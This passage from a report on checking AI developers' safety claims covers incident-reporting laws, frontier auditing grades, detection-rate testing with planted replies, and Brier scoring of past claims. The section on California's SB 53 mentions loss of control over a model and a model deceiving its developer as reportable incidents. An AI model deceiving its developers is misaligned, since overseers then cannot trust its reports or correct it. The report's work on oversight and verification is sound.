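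The company also has to keep the definition of a harmful reply that it used before release. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that the scores predicted reoffending equally accurately for each group. They disagreed because they defined fairness differently, so more data wouldn't have settled the dispute.

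### Existing monitoring and reporting rules

Public records of AI incidents can't replace a company's own monitoring. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell consider these severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only of very serious events. The rise is hard to interpret without knowing how much AI use grew over the same period. Claim A would permit 1,000 harmful replies from a single model in a year, nearly three times the number of incidents recorded worldwide in 2025.

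Planned monitoring is uncommon even in medicine. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, found evidence of traceability, a broader category that includes record-keeping as well as continuous evaluation, in 43 of 519 public summaries of AI devices (8.3%). They had already excluded 586 summaries with no relevant evidence, so the share of all summaries was about 4%. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without saying so in the summaries, but a hospital couldn't tell from reading them.

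*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. A general-purpose chat model doesn't count as high-risk merely because many people use it.

Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must also track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. Those who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to file a first report within 10 days of learning that a model may have been involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. They also agree to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

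California enacted SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, in September 2025. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers certain cases of stolen model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer. It also covers harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

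The 20 confirmed replies alone would probably not trigger a report under any of these rules. The EU's rules would apply if a user were seriously harmed and the company had reason to suspect a link. A suicide after an ordinary conversation would probably fall outside SB 53. Public reports are therefore poor evidence for Claim A, and they would be worse for Claim B, since nobody has to report that a user has become dependent.

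### What frontier AI auditing would add

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims using confidential information, including staff interviews and details of how a model works. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters like company governance once or twice a year, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would continuously track things that can change overnight, such as a model's settings. If an assumption behind a finding stopped being true, the finding would be automatically suspended until someone reviewed it.

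The proposal also grades audits, from AI Assurance Level 1 to Level 4. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. At Level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe Level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

An auditor would be especially useful for measuring the detection rate in Claim A. If company staff chose the 200 planted replies, they could pick easy ones, perhaps without meaning to. An auditor could write the replies instead and keep them secret from the people who run the monitors.

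There is still no agreement on how much a model has to change before it needs a new review. Companies that choose and pay their auditors may favour lenient ones, so the proposal calls for other ways of paying auditors. Several of its contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, which gives them relevant experience and an interest in more auditing.

### Scoring past statements

Once several statements have expired, outsiders can check how reliable the developer has been. They need a list of every claim it published, including those about retired models, and a verdict on whether each one held, failed or remains unsettled. Claims the developer rated as highly certain should fail less often than those it rated as less certain. If they don't, buyers can't use the ratings to judge how much to rely on a claim.

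If the developer also gave probabilities, an outsider can grade them with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim held and 0 if it failed. A claim given a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it holds and 0.81 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

A short record is weak evidence of how reliable a developer's claims are. If all ten of a developer's claims have held, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is still 26%. Suppose a developer suggests that 90% of its high-certainty claims hold. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the true figure is lower, an outsider would need roughly 20 settled claims if the true figure is 70%, and roughly 70 claims if it is 80%. A developer that released a model every eight weeks and made three such claims about each would need about a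 year to reach 20 claims and three and a half years to reach 70. It would take longer if the claims tended to fail together.

Forecasts of exact rates provide evidence faster than claims that either hold or fail, because an outsider can measure how far off each forecast was. OpenAI, for example, compared its forecasts with later rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

A developer could improve its score by making easy claims, such as that a model will give no more than one harmful reply per hundred conversations. Outsiders should therefore compare its forecasts with the assumption that each new model will behave like the last. They should also report how many claims, like Claim C, remain unsettled.

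The score also doesn't show whether a statement was right because of good evidence or luck, so someone still has to read the reasons behind the ratings. METR, for example, found Anthropic's own evidence about automated research inadequate but agreed with the company's conclusion, partly because of evidence that emerged after release.

### When the model is gone before the data arrive

If the company replaces the model before a twelve-month study of dependence ends, the result will come too late for anyone deciding whether to use that model. This is a serious problem for Claim B but doesn't affect Claim A, since the first update takes a month.

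The company can still use the result to test its method of prediction. On release day, it had to guess how much dependence would increase between the sixth and twelfth months. Suppose it completes the study for three models and finds that the rate grew by factors of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.7. If 1.5% of the fourth model's users were dependent after six months, the company could predict a rate of 2.1% to 2.6% after twelve, which is below the 3% threshold. If 2% were dependent, the prediction would be 2.8% to 3.4%, and the claim would remain in doubt.

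Three models are a small sample, and a fourth with a new voice or memory might not follow the same pattern. But a prediction based on three completed studies is better than one based on none, and the company can make such a prediction only if it continues each study after retiring the model.

The app will move many participants to newer models during the study, so the company could also add a version of Claim B about regular users of the app, whichever model it runs. A study of that claim would remain relevant when the model changes, and a school choosing an app for the next few years may care more about the app than about any one model.
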